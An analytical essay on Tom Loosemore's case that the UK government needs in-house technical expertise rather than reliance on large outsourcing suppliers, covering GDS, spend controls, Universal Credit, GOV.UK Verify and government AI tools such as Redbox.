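# Tom Loosemore on in-house skills, outsourcing and AI in government

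## Who is Tom Loosemore, and what is the argument?

Tom Loosemore is a former technology journalist who co-founded the Government Digital Service (GDS), the central digital team that the UK government set up in 2011. He is now a partner at Public Digital, a consultancy that advises governments. He argues that a government must understand the technology it depends on and employ people who do, and that it loses control of its own services if it leaves both the work and the understanding to large suppliers. The argument grew out of ordinary government IT, such as benefit systems, licensing databases and websites. Departments now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI). Loosemore has written about that too, but his writing on AI overlaps less with his case against outsourcing than one might expect.

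### From journalism to GDS

In the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Tech States Podcast with Tom Loosemore* (2018), Loosemore traced these ideas back to the late 1990s. After some years reporting on internet companies and working on the web, partly at the BBC, Loosemore joined a group of people who wanted to use the internet to improve democracy. They built a tool that let people fax their MP, and later TheyWorkForYou, a site that helps people follow what their MP does. In 2001 Loosemore and Mike Bracken, the other co-founder of GDS, wrote an article for the *New Statesman* calling for a change of culture in government. Loosemore recalled that officials at the time thought you bought a digital service from a large supplier "like you would buy a motorway". Internet companies, by contrast, worked in small teams, gave users an early version and kept correcting it.

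The chance to act on this came in 2010. Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, which sits at the centre of the UK government, asked the entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox to review Directgov, then the main government website. The Government Digital Service's *A GDS Story 2010* records that Loosemore helped Lane Fox, and he has spoken of helping to write the report.

The report, *Directgov 2010 and beyond* (Lane Fox, 2010), was a letter dated 14 October 2010 that made four recommendations. Directgov should become the front end for every department's online transactions. It should also open those transactions to outside companies and charities, through interfaces that let one piece of software use another. A new central team should control the government's online publishing. A chief executive for digital should have absolute authority over users' experience of online services and the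 power to direct all government online spending. In *Francis Maude's reply to Martha Lane Fox's letter*, Maude (2010) said he was "minded to accept" the proposals in full. The following March, the Government Digital Service (2011) announced its new name and explained that it had been formed by merging Directgov with two Cabinet Office teams. Its first leader, Chris Chant, had already given Loosemore the job of finding people to build a trial version of what became GOV.UK. Loosemore served as deputy director until 2015.

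Lane Fox's letter is about government websites and online transactions. She complains of duplication, fragmented leadership and services that suit departments better than citizens, but she does not attack outsourcing. The sums are modest by the standards of government IT: about £560 million a year spent on websites, and possible savings of £1.3 billion a year if 30% of contacts with government services moved online. Eight years later, Loosemore summarised her as saying that the government was spending "billions of pounds very poorly". That is a fair description of his own view, but it is stronger than what she wrote.

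### Government IT before 2010, as Loosemore told it

Loosemore made the argument most fully in his evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 27 November 2018, which the committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) prints in full. Dafydd Vaughan, a software developer and former technical lead at GDS, also gave evidence at the session, which was about government IT in general.

Loosemore told the MPs that senior officials in the 1990s and 2000s found technology "a bit scary" and outsourced it to "nice men in suits", who would spend the money and take the risk away. This cost billions of pounds, and Loosemore called the quality of the resulting services "lamentable" for the price. Procurement rules seemed almost designed to admit only very large businesses, and civil service recruitment pushed technical people away. Vaughan said that before 2010, developers who wanted to build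 public services would almost certainly have had to consider joining one of the big outsourcing firms, which Vaughan, like many later colleagues, did not want to do.

*In-house capability* means the skills that let a government's own staff design, buy, run and change technology. Staff don't have to write all the code themselves. Loosemore told the committee that government should possibly not be writing basic code at all, and that the serious loss was of people who understood what a system's architecture should be and how to buy the right parts from the right suppliers.

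A *system integrator* is a large contractor that a client pays to assemble and run a whole IT system. When the UK government later broke up its biggest contracts, somebody still had to do this job, so departments "became their own systems integrators", according to Think Digital Partners' *A decade after breaking up Big IT* (2025). They had dozens of suppliers to coordinate and too few people who knew how.

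*Lock-in* occurs when a customer stays with a supplier because leaving would be too expensive or would mean losing too much knowledge. Vaughan gave the committee an example from the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency, whose outsourced IT contract grew from 10 years to 15 and then to 25 before the agency took the work back.

In Loosemore's account, a department wrote a specification for the whole service at the start, and a supplier agreed to deliver it. The specification turned out to be wrong, as usually happens with complicated services, and the supplier then charged for each change. "That was the business model", Loosemore said. Suppliers also kept their best teams for banks and other clients who paid more, so government got what Loosemore called the "C-team".

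Loosemore spent four years trying to replace the system he describes, and the other witness that morning had been on the same side, but his account also had support outside GDS. He told the committee that all parties agreed on the need for change. Tom Watson, a former Cabinet Office minister and by then an opposition Labour MP, called the Lane Fox plan a policy "that we should wholeheartedly endorse" within days of its publication (Watson, 2010). Loosemore also conceded that other governments and many large private companies had the same faults.

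### The argument in steps

Loosemore has never laid the case out as a formal chain, least of all for AI. Put in order, it goes as follows.

1. A buyer who does not understand a technology cannot choose it well, judge its price, check the work or change it afterwards. Loosemore stated the heart of this in November 2018, about technology in general: "How can you buy something if you do not understand it yourself?" The points about price, checking and change come from the same session, in the remarks on change fees and weak supplier teams, and those were about IT.

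2. Outsourcing removes that understanding. Loosemore said this in November 2018, about IT. The example was the Department for Work and Pensions, which by 2010 had outsourced its knowledge of technology almost completely. One person was left who knew what was in the systems, and that person was close to retirement.

3. The same departments buy AI under the same rules, so the weakness carries over. Loosemore did not say this in 2018, and does not say it in the posts on AI of October and November 2026. It is an inference from the earlier evidence.

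4. A government therefore needs its own experts in order to use AI. Loosemore did say this about AI, in November 2026, but for other reasons than the failures of outsourcing.

The claim about buyers is not quite true as it stands. Few people who buy a car could explain its gearbox, but they can rely on reviews, warranties and the existence of other car makers. Loosemore's position allows for this, since it lets government buy commodity technology (standard products that many customers use in much the same form) from specialist companies. The claim applies to systems that only one customer will ever own, because no other buyer has found the faults first. Loosemore compared the skills needed for these systems to legal skills, since government employs thousands of lawyers while recognising that others practise law too.

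Greenway and Loosemore raise a harder difficulty in *The Radical How*, a 2024 paper on reforming how government delivers change. They say that when a contract covers several years and a complex social problem, usually neither the buyer nor the supplier knows what to contract for. If so, even a department full of engineers could not write the perfect specification. An MP had asked Loosemore in 2018 whether government was simply bad at specifying what it wanted. Loosemore replied that believing in the specification was itself the mistake, and that it was better to start small and learn. On this view, in-house skill still matters, but for noticing early that something is wrong and changing course. Vaughan added that even the small-steps method needs technical understanding inside government.

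How much knowledge a department loses through outsourcing depends on how much it outsources. People learn a system by running it, so when a contractor runs it, the contractor's staff learn how it works, while the officials who remember retire. But a department can hire contractors and still keep a core of people who understand what the contractors do, as Loosemore accepted ("It is not binary"). The damage comes from outsourcing nearly everything, including the knowledge of what the department has bought. Outsourcing the work does not remove the risk either. *Does technology outsourcing still have a role in the public sector* (2020), a personal view on a government blog, says that damage to reputation falls back on the client whatever the contract says.

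The step from IT to AI has the least support. In 2018, Loosemore came closest to making it when the MP Darren Jones asked whether the health service had needed to give patient data to DeepMind, Google's AI company, or could have hired data scientists and kept the value for itself. Loosemore answered that the model should be the same "for any technology", and called the NHS's failure to invest in data science "terrifying". "Any technology" plainly includes AI, but Loosemore was stating a principle about skills, not a finding about how departments buy AI.

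The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) puts public sector spending on digital programmes and technology at at least £14 billion a year. It counts 6,000 people in the government's commercial function, who support buying of every kind. In the Crown Commercial Service, a central buying body, 120 people have a digital focus. The comparison is rough, because the spending figure covers the whole public sector and the staff figures do not, and a head count doesn't measure skill. Still, it suggests that few people will be buying AI for government. In Computer Weekly's *How to make AI work for Britain*, another writer draws the connection that Loosemore leaves open, asking whether government is building the capability to buy AI as fast as it signs the contracts.

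But whether the weakness carries over to AI depends on how a department uses it. A chatbot subscription is much closer to a commodity than the custom-built systems of the 2000s were, and the department may be able to cancel it next year. If a department instead lets a supplier build a model into its decisions about benefits, it is back in the old position, or perhaps a worse one, since it may struggle even to say what correct output looks like.

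### Using AI and governing it

Two claims about why government needs skilled staff tend to be conflated here. The first is that it needs them to use AI well, which means seeing where AI helps, building a service with it and keeping that service working. The second is that it needs them to govern AI, which means choosing which decisions a machine may make, testing whether it makes them properly and stopping it when it does not.

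Loosemore has made the claim about use more often. *The Radical How* argues that a civil service which adopted the working habits of internet companies would adapt better to technologies like AI. That claim is about how teams work and doesn't mention suppliers. In *What the Cabinet Secretary's new Frontier Teams will need*, Loosemore (2026) asks for small expert teams that combine different professions, and warns departments against buying chatbots and software licences piecemeal. *Old Challenge in the New Era* (2025), an independent paper on AI in the public sector, similarly concludes that policy should shift from acquiring technology to sustained investment in the organisational capabilities needed to benefit from it.

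Loosemore has said less about governing. In the November 2026 post, he argues that Whitehall is not yet good enough at defining and evaluating good automated decisions, and that it should for now keep large language models out of live benefits, tax and health services. He made an earlier version of this argument, about data, in the 2018 podcast. Asked who should staff an independent regulator of a government built on shared data, he wanted people who "deeply understand" how the state can combine and target data in ways that undermine citizens' rights, and was disappointed that so few senior civil servants had that understanding.

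The two claims involve different people in different places. Skills for using AI belong in the department that runs the service. Some of the skills for governing it probably belong with a regulator or an auditor, because a team that is proud of a system it built is a poor judge of whether to switch it off. A government could therefore follow Loosemore's advice on expert teams fully and still be bad at oversight. Both remarks on oversight concern the state's own systems, and the argument about outsourcing does not settle whether a government needs similar experts to regulate the companies that make AI models.

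Two other recent pieces by Loosemore, *The end to governing in prose* (2026) and the Computer Weekly opinion article *Flood warning*, are about citizens who use AI to send government more claims and appeals than it can handle. Neither discusses suppliers or in-house skills, so neither applies the outsourcing argument to AI.

### Public Digital's interest

Governments pay Public Digital to help them do what Loosemore recommends. Loosemore was open about this with the committee, naming the firm and its business in the first answer and later saying that the first thing it does with "pretty much all our clients" is help them set up a government digital service. By 2024 the firm had advised more than 40 governments. Public Digital's *Why we should radically change how we do change* (2024) acknowledges that *The Radical How* was also commissioned work, paid for by Nesta, an innovation agency.

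This commercial interest does not make the argument wrong. Loosemore argued against government buying services the way it buys motorways in 2001, long before there was a firm to profit from it, and the large suppliers on the other side have far more money at stake. The firm's interest is also mixed. A fully capable government would need fewer consultants, and *The Radical How* recommends a national college for civil servants partly on the ground that it would pay for itself in saved consultancy fees. But the firm sells help with the transition, which gives it a reason to believe that most governments need one and that a central digital team is the place to start.

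Loosemore is a founder of GDS who now sells its methods. That interest matters most where his argument rests on his own recollections, such as those of the lone expert at the Department for Work and Pensions and the second-rate supplier teams. These accounts need a second source before readers rely on them heavily. Readers can test his reasoning about buyers and knowledge without having to trust him.

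## What did GDS change about buying technology, and did it last?

Auditors followed GDS closely from its early years, and their records largely support Loosemore's recollection of Universal Credit, the benefit whose computer system GDS helped to rescue. The auditors were more critical of the savings GDS claimed and of its identity service, GOV.UK Verify.

### How spend controls worked

*Spend controls* gave a central team the power to examine and refuse a department's technology spending before the department committed the money. In evidence printed in the Science and Technology Committee's *Digital Government* (2018), Loosemore called this "the most important lever that GDS had", though one it kept quiet about. The controls grew out of the spending restrictions that the new coalition government introduced in May 2010, and took their lasting form in March 2011.

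Cabinet Office guidance required departments to send the GDS approvals team a control form and a business case. In the form, the Cabinet Office asked for summaries of the project and the proposed technology, each in no more than 300 words, and promised a decision within 28 days. Bakhshi (2014), in *How to get through spend controls (for policy makers)*, advised officials to start with the Technology Code of Practice, a set of principles for departments that included not relying on a single outside supplier.

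The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017) describes the process as of March 2017. Eight people in GDS handled about 500 requests a year, and big programmes had to return for approval at each key stage. The approval threshold was £5 million for most technology, such as internal administrative systems, and £100,000 for spending on online services. Public websites, apps and online transactions needed approval whatever they cost, as did any project that checked citizens' identities. The Minister for the Cabinet Office made the final decision on technology spending above £5 million, while the Treasury and the government's commercial and major-projects teams also examined some of the larger or more unusual cases. Under the 2018 rules, according to PublicTechnology's *Cabinet Office revamps technology spend controls*, the minister could attach conditions to a case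 or reject it, and the department could then amend and resubmit it.

The low thresholds meant that GDS's team of eight spent 47% of its time on requests of up to £1 million, which produced 1% of the savings it claimed in 2015-16. That looks like a poor use of staff, but saving money was only part of the purpose. GDS also wanted to stop confusing public websites, which can be quite cheap. A more serious weakness was that GDS saw many programmes too late. In 2016-17, 40% of the programmes that reached it with a full business case were new to it, and by that stage a department has usually made its main choices.

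Loosemore said GDS used the controls differently with different departments. The Home Office was keen to change in 2013 and 2014, so GDS told it to get on with the work and came back every three months. Other departments, which Loosemore would not name, were "rather wedded" to contracts worth £1 billion a year, and GDS supervised them much more closely. This was sensible, but it made a department's freedom depend on what a small central team thought of its leaders. Officials also told the auditors that the standards were so broad that it was hard to predict how GDS would apply them.

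### Smaller contracts and the Digital Marketplace

The controls enforced new rules about what departments should buy. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance on ICT Contracts less than £100m* took effect in April 2012. A ministerial answer reproduced in UKPOL's *Simon Kirby* (2014) set out the "red lines", under which government would sign no IT contract worth more than £100 million without an exceptional reason. The limit was meant to let more suppliers compete.

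Smaller contracts only help if the components work together, so GDS pressed departments to use open standards. These are published formats and interfaces that any supplier can build to, which lets a department replace one firm's component with another's. GDS also worked with the Crown Commercial Service on G-Cloud, a set of agreements under which public bodies can buy cloud and specialist services without running a full tender each time. Public bodies bought these services through an online catalogue called the Digital Marketplace.

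Loosemore told the committee that the marketplace had thousands of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) on it. The chair, Norman Lamb, replied that the big players still dominated the market. Both were right. By November 2016, SMEs had made 64% of sales through G-Cloud by volume. But in 2015-16 large firms took 94% of government's spending with digital and technology suppliers, down less than one percentage point from 2012-13. The National Audit Office warned that the data behind the 94% were incomplete, but no plausible correction would show small firms dominating the market.

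Loosemore did not really dispute this, and said there was "an enormous way to go". Vaughan thought departments still bundled work into lots too big for a small firm. Loosemore also thought that a start-up selling to government cannot serve only the easy customers or build things that occasionally fail. He wanted both sides to do the dull work of learning each other's requirements.

### Universal Credit

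Universal Credit was to replace six benefits for people of working age, which cost the government £67 billion in 2012-13. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had already outsourced its technical knowledge when it began building the system using *agile* development, a method it had never used on this scale. Internet companies work this way, releasing an early version and then correcting it. The department hoped to settle the policy and build the software at the same time.

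The National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2013) reports that the department set October 2013 as the date for national roll-out and could not later explain why, although it had estimated that a conventional approach would take until April 2015. Agile working fitted badly with the department's existing contracts, and in January 2012 it switched to a hybrid of agile and conventional methods. Reviewers warned repeatedly that nobody had a detailed picture of how the whole system would work, and by mid-2012 the department could not agree what security it needed. In October 2012 the Cabinet Office rejected its proposed hardware and networks, which shows that the centre could say no to a flagship programme.

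The following February, the Major Projects Authority, which reviewed large government programmes, reported serious concerns, and the government began a 13-week "reset". Loosemore, who was on the review team, told MPs that it forced the programme to stop after three years and "£450-odd million", with not very much to show for it. His figure is close to the audited £425 million spent up to April 2013, which covers the whole programme, including £303 million for contracts to design and develop IT. By the end of July 2013, a pilot at four sites had taken about 1,000 new claims, all of the simplest kind, and staff still had to do some of the processing by hand. The National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions 2012-13 accounts* records that the department wrote off £40.1 million of assets it would never use, and spent another £91 million on assets that would support only a limited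 service.

Outsourcing was clearly to blame for some of this. The department paid contractors without properly reviewing their work and did not know how its spending related to progress. The auditors told it to rely less on suppliers for important decisions and to develop enough in-house capability to commission and manage IT. But they also found a "good news" culture in which people did not report problems to their superiors, and the programme had five leaders from mid-2012. Employing more engineers would not have made the deadline less arbitrary, although they might have told ministers sooner that it could not be met.

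Loosemore said that after the reset, the department moved policy, operations and technology staff from three cities into one place and took back control of the technology. Several of his GDS colleagues joined the department permanently. For a time in 2013, ministers sat with the team every week. The team would use research with claimants to show where the policy was causing trouble, and the ministers would change it on the spot.

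By 2018 Loosemore was confident that what still hurt claimants, such as the wait for a first payment, came from policy, not the system. Martin Whitfield, an MP on the committee, described a case that suggested otherwise. An EU citizen had applied online, received nothing and telephoned, then found that officials were looking at a different screen from the one the claimant had filled in. Loosemore answered that one person in the department was now accountable for fixing such problems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025), which is otherwise scathing about government technology, gives the general picture some outside support by counting Universal Credit among its "standout initiatives".

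Loosemore also conceded that expecting the DWP to stop outsourcing and go agile all at once "may have been an ask too far in 2010". Even working in small steps takes technical understanding, as Vaughan told the committee, and the DWP had little. This suggests that a department needs to recover its own expertise before it changes its methods, or at least while it does. GDS was urging both changes on departments that had neither the expertise nor the new methods.

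### The DVLA, and the trouble with many suppliers

Vaughan gave the other example of a department taking back control. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) brought its IT back in-house in 2015 and 2016. Vaughan told the MPs that the agency could then change its services much more quickly and that the new services were much cheaper, but gave no figures.

The nearest published figure is in UKAuthority's *Audit shows £1.7 billion in reduced costs for 2014-15 against 2009-10*, which credits DVLA with £30 million from negotiations and savings on its IT contract. Since that figure covers the year to spring 2015, it mostly shows that the price of the old contract could be reduced, and is little evidence of what the work costs in-house. A senior DVLA leader told the 2025 review that more than 80% of the agency's services were online, but that it still processed 45,000 items of post a day.

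The main criticism of these reforms is that departments had to act as their own system integrators without the staff for it, and had to work out who was at fault when something broke. The National Audit Office raised this in 2017, drawing on its earlier work on the tax authority's huge Aspire contract. It said departments would need to recruit people who could manage several suppliers and integrate their services. GDS had already had to clarify its guidance because the new kinds of contract confused departments.

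The criticism is fair, and Vaughan partly made it himself when he told the committee that government would need more skill to manage smaller contracts. Government did not gain enough people with those skills. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology survey, only 28% of respondents thought their organisation could properly monitor and drive suppliers' performance. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Government's relationship with digital technology suppliers* (2025), that committee's chair complained that 15 people in the central commercial function dealt with the 19 largest digital suppliers.

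But government would still need those people if it went back to a single large contractor. The DWP lacked the same skills before its contracts were broken up, so it could not control its suppliers. With a prime contractor, the shortage stays hidden for longer because the contractor does the coordinating until the client wants to change something or leave. The criticism therefore applies more to the order in which government did things than to the aim. It would have been wiser to hire the people first and let the big contracts lapse as the new staff became ready.

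### The funding GDS did not change

When Loosemore was asked what he would do if he were put in charge, he first talked about the Treasury. He said GDS had not managed to change how the Treasury paid for technology.

Government separates capital spending, which buys assets, from operating spending, which covers running costs such as salaries and subscriptions. Capital suits a project with a fixed plan and an end date. A department writes a business case that forecasts costs and benefits for five or ten years, receives the money, builds the asset and disbands the team. Loosemore called such forecasts "fiction". He wanted the Treasury to pay continuously for teams to improve a service, and to judge them by whether the service gets better.

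The government's own reviewers now agree with much of this. The 2025 review found that operating money made up less than half of central government's digital funding in the 2021 Spending Review, against 78% among comparable organisations. HM Treasury's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (2025) praises GOV.UK Notify, a GDS service that sends texts, emails and letters for other public bodies. Continuous funding let it switch quickly to sending millions of messages during the pandemic. The same review says such cases "remain exceptions" and proposes trials of new funding models, including staged funding for technologies such as AI, with the aim of making them normal by the 2027 Spending Review.

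Two of the review's findings complicate Loosemore's account. The Treasury was not the only obstacle, because its existing guidance already allowed agile funding that many departments were not using, and interviewees blamed much of the excessive paperwork on departments' own internal checks. The review also found that departments under pressure tend to cut running costs mid-year, so a lasting team paid from the operating budget may be easier to cut than a capital project publicly associated with a minister. Changing the type of funding would not be enough unless someone also protected it.

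### What the auditors could confirm

The Government Digital Service's *How digital and technology transformation saved* (2015) claimed savings of £1.7 billion in 2014-15 and £3.56 billion over three years, measured against spending in 2009-10. Most of the savings came from work in departments. GDS attributed just over £600 million of the 2014-15 figure to its own work, including £391 million from spend controls. It reported that the controls saved £1.3 billion over the five years to April 2016.

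These numbers are hard to check because they depend on what departments would have spent if nobody had stopped them. A department that expects GDS to cut its request may also ask for more than it needs. The National Audit Office accepted that the controls had reduced spending. It estimated that government spent £316 million less on IT in 2011-12 than it otherwise would have, and that £145 million of this was likely to last, Out-Law News reported. Some of the rest came from spending that government had stopped that year but that departments might submit again later (National Audit Office, 2013). The National Audit Office could not validate a separate £348 million that the Cabinet Office claimed to have saved by renegotiating with large suppliers, because the data were too limited.

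Checks on GDS's savings figures did not improve steadily. For 2013-14, the auditors found that GDS had left out some relevant costs, according to Tech Monitor. In one case it had initially counted a saving without deducting the cost of the customised software support that the chosen option needed. For 2015-16, the government's internal auditors gave only "moderate" assurance, because the savings rested on business-case projections that nobody could confirm until the projects finished. The controls almost certainly saved hundreds of millions of pounds, but the £1.3 billion figure is GDS's own estimate.

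GDS's showcase projects had a mixed record as well. In 2012 it picked 25 services to redesign from end to end. When it reviewed them in 2015, only 12 of the 22 with usable data showed benefits greater than their costs, and in nearly two-thirds the better website had not led to improvements in the older systems behind it.

### GOV.UK Verify

Verify is the hardest project for GDS's admirers to defend, because GDS ran it. GDS intended it to give people a single way to prove their identity to any government service, with private companies doing the checking. Public trials began in October 2014, and the business case forecast 25 million users by April 2020.

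In February 2017 GOV.UK Verify had 1.1 million accounts. GDS had expected more than 100 services to be using it by 2016, but only 12 were, and nine of those also let people log in another way. The companies verified about 70% of the people who completed an application, against a target of 90%. Some people who were verified still could not use a service, because departments could not match them to their older records.

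The auditors' explanation was that GDS had not fully analysed how existing services identified their customers or stored data about them, so it had skimped on the early research it told every other team to do. Departments also had little reason to adopt a product that cost them £1.20 for each confirmed user, plus the cost of adapting their own systems. The spend controls may have made matters worse. Any project that checked citizens' identities needed GDS approval, whatever its price, so the team promoting Verify sat in the same organisation as the team that could refuse its rivals. That is an inference from the rules, and the auditors did not accuse GDS of abusing its position. It suggests a limit to Loosemore's case for a strong centre, because a centre that builds its own products also needs someone who can refuse to fund them.

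By 2021 government had 44 different accounts and methods for proving identity, the duplication Verify was meant to end. GDS has since built One Login for the same purpose, and it had more than three million accounts by October 2024.

### The controls after 2015

Loosemore thought the controls lost their force soon after he left. Someone had told him departments now treated the GDS reviewers "like birdwatchers", who turned up and looked. He told the MPs he would bring the controls back "tomorrow".

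This was second-hand, and the controls had not disappeared. GDS reported £339 million of savings from them in 2015-16, not far below the year before. From 2017 GDS changed its method and reviewed departments' plans for the next 18 months as a whole, partly because its own team was so small. By 2024 the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) ran the controls. *Understanding the new digital and technology spend controls* (2024) says CDDO wanted departments to approve their own low- and medium-risk spending under "earned autonomy", which was close to what Loosemore had done with the Home Office.

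The government then went much further. The Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025) made the case for abolition, arguing that departments now had their own experts and central checks only duplicated theirs. Departments had submitted about 2,400 digital cases between January and October 2025, and GDS had approved 79% without conditions, many of them within a day. Eight linked programmes at the tax authority had passed through as many as 40 central approval and assurance points.

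The delays were real, but the 79% approval rate doesn't show whether the controls worked. Departments tend to fix their plans first when they know someone will check them, and GDS advisers used to raise problems before a case reached the minister, so a very effective control would produce a high approval rate, as would a useless one. The remaining fifth is also substantial, at about 500 cases in ten months.

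The digital and technology spend controls ended on 1 April 2026. Under the *Digital Assurance Playbook* (2026), departments make most of these spending decisions themselves, which in effect gives every department the freedom that the Home Office once had to earn. Departments list any planned technology spending above £5 million, over its whole life, on a pipeline that GDS and the Treasury can see. GDS still advises on the riskiest projects but no longer approves ordinary spending.

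The Treasury must still approve spending above each department's limit, and proposals of any size that are "novel, contentious or repercussive". The official guidance, *Getting approval to spend money on a service*, gives using AI without internal expertise as an example of "novel". This is very close to Loosemore's principle about buying what you do not understand. But the rule relies on the department to recognise that it lacks the expertise, and a cheap AI contract does not have to appear on the central pipeline.

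## What should a government build itself, and what can it safely buy?

Departments now approve most of their own technology spending, so they largely decide for themselves whether to build a tool or buy one. Loosemore gave a rule for that choice in the 2018 evidence to the Science and Technology Committee. The rule works fairly well for AI tools, but it treats standard products as safe to buy, and government now depends heavily on a few companies that sell them.

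### The rule

Loosemore said government should buy commodity technology directly from the companies that specialise in it, not through a big system integrator. If it needs "something very special", it should commission that from the right kind of business. If it needs to keep a technology "really close" and nobody yet sells it as a commodity, government should build it internally.

The first part of the rule is aimed at departments that buy cloud hosting through an integrator. They pay for a middleman, and the integrator's staff, rather than their own, learn how the hosting works. Loosemore pointed out that the companies "reinventing the world around us" went straight to cloud providers and to talented small firms. He was also delighted that the Department for Work and Pensions had used a small start-up to power its job search engine, which fits the second part of the rule.

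He gave no example of the third part, but GOV.UK is a reasonable one. Loosemore told the MPs that its team released new software ten times a day, compared with government's previous rate of once every six months. A team can hardly work at that pace if a contractor charges for every change.

The rule does not settle every case, because avoiding duplication sometimes matters more than whether government builds or buys. Taking card payments is a very standard service, which departments should buy under a literal reading of the rule. Yet Loosemore praised GOV.UK Pay, a payments platform run by a GDS team, and complained that many departments refused to use it. He objected to government having hundreds of different ways of taking a payment.

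Loosemore wanted "the right blend" of in-house and outside work, and his comparison with government lawyers suggests how that could work. A department with good lawyers can still send a case to an outside firm, and it will know what to ask for and whether the advice is any good. Vaughan thought government needed some technical skill even to pick the right type of contract.

It also needs that skill to apply the rule, because somebody has to decide whether a product is a commodity. A supplier has reason to present a standard product as special to get a high price, and may call an unusual product standard to reassure the buyer. A department without its own experts would probably have to take the supplier's word for it.

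### The NHS and DeepMind

Loosemore gave the rule as part of his answer to Darren Jones's question about the NHS and DeepMind. Jones had put the same question to a minister during an earlier inquiry into decision-making algorithms, and the minister had replied that the health service had to use private providers because it lacked the capacity to do the work itself.

Applying the rule to DeepMind's tools takes some inference, because Loosemore did not say that the NHS should have built them. In 2018 the analysis of patient records with machine learning was not a commodity, and there are few things government has more reason to keep under close control. It therefore seems to be something government should build itself, or at least commission very carefully.

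The minister's answer was honest, but outsourcing tends to prolong the shortage that the minister used to justify it. If the NHS hands over the work because it has no data scientists, it gives data scientists little reason to join. However, hiring takes years and patients may benefit from a tool now, so a partnership can be the right choice in the short run if the NHS uses the time to recruit.

The rule does not cover Jones's other worry, about who keeps the value of the data. An NHS with excellent data scientists could understand a deal and still sell the data too cheaply, because pricing data is a different skill from building models with it.

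The NHS did later have people who could work on such tools. NHS England's *Redbox Copilot* describes how its staff joined a cross-departmental team building an AI assistant for civil servants.

### Redbox, built and then dropped

Redbox let civil servants ask questions about their own documents. It searched the documents for relevant passages and passed them to a large language model, which wrote the answer. This method, *retrieval-augmented generation*, ties the answer to particular texts so that the reader can check it. The NHS England staff worked mainly on making the tool give references for its statements and making those references accurate.

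*Redbox*, an official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists the tool's owner as the Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers, and reports no external supplier. But the model that NHS England describes was Claude, which belongs to the US company Anthropic. So even for this in-house tool, government built only the part that handled its documents and used a private company's model for the rest.

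The government had a fair reason to build Redbox. *Redbox*, the record from the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), explains that civil servants could already use public AI models but could not share classified information with them. The Incubator had published the code for anyone to reuse, and DBT's leaders thought it mature enough to adopt. They also knew of an alternative, Microsoft's Copilot, which the department was planning to study separately.

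The Incubator retired the Redbox code in December 2025 (Dennen and Chernbumroong, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, 2026). Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, gave the official explanation in a letter to MPs (Global Government Forum, *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*, 2026). He wrote that the closed pilots had shown how AI could make office work more efficient, but that several were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". The engineers would move to problems in areas such as social housing and education. The account of the letter does not include Redbox's cost, so it is impossible to judge whether government would have saved money by waiting for the market to supply an alternative.

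This gives critics of in-house building a decent case. Government put scarce engineers on a general document assistant while some of the world's largest companies were building the same thing. The Copilot study was already planned, so the way the project ended could not have been very surprising. The US Air Force also shut down its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, which its research laboratory had developed and released in June 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

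But under Loosemore's rule, government should build only what is *not yet* a commodity, which implies that it should stop once it can buy an equivalent. On that reading, Redbox went roughly as it should have. Civil servants got a tool they could use with sensitive papers before they could safely buy one, and the Incubator dropped it when better products were widely available. The Air Force made much the same argument about NIPRGPT, saying that data on how people used it had informed the wider defence department's plans for AI.

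This defence is a little too convenient, because anyone can say that the market caught up with an abandoned project, so it helps to look at which tools survived. DBT kept its own version of Redbox, which had diverged from the original over two years of work with users, and renamed it DBT Assist. Apolitical's *DBT Assist* describes a set of tools for repeatable tasks "where generic AI falls short", such as checking the quality of submissions to ministers. DSIT also kept Extract, which digitises old planning documents, and Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations. Few customers outside government need these jobs done, so under the rule these tools should last longer than a general assistant.

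Redbox is decent evidence for the rule, but the closures as a whole are not. DSIT also closed Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, and Medguard, a support tool for pharmacists. Both sound more specialised than Redbox. Murray said only that "several" of the pilots had been superseded, and the letter also mentioned shifting attention to "frontline big bets", so some may have closed because ministers had other priorities.

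The clearest advantage of building Redbox in-house was that, when the project ended, one department could stop and another could carry on without either having to negotiate with a supplier. This was possible because the code was open.

### Commodities that are hard to leave

Loosemore praised companies that went straight to cloud providers, treating the cloud as the obvious example of something to buy. Tech Policy Press' *The path to a sovereign tech stack* argues that the cloud is not fully a commodity. Electricity and internet connections are interchangeable, so a customer can change supplier without rebuilding anything. But Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched its storage service in 2006, and Microsoft entered the market two years later with an incompatible one. Software written for one company's cloud may therefore need expensive changes to run on another's.

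A product can be a commodity when a department buys it and stop being one in practice after a few years of use. Loosemore gave part of the answer in 2018, when he said government should be moving towards open standards and smaller contracts as well as commodity technology. But the rule as he stated it covers only the kind of product a department is buying, and it also needs to cover what leaving that product would cost.

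The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which now does the job of Loosemore's committee, took up that question in June 2026. *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that the public sector depended on a small number of large providers, naming Palantir, Microsoft and AWS, and that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable with this". The committee's main cloud example, reported in Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*, was a ten-year deal worth £472 million that HM Revenue & Customs, the tax authority, agreed with AWS in March 2026. AWS was the only bidder. Government spends about £10 billion a year on cloud services.

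If cloud hosting were fully interchangeable, a contract of that size would have attracted more than one bid. The deal also closely resembles what Loosemore complained about in 2018, when he said that a strong centre should not let a department sign "another £400 million contract over 10 years" just to avoid a fight. The tax authority agreed the deal in the last weeks of the spend controls, which evidently did not prevent it. It may still have been the cheapest option, since moving large systems to another cloud also costs money. Lock-in usually happens this way, through renewals that can each be sensible but together leave the customer with no choice.

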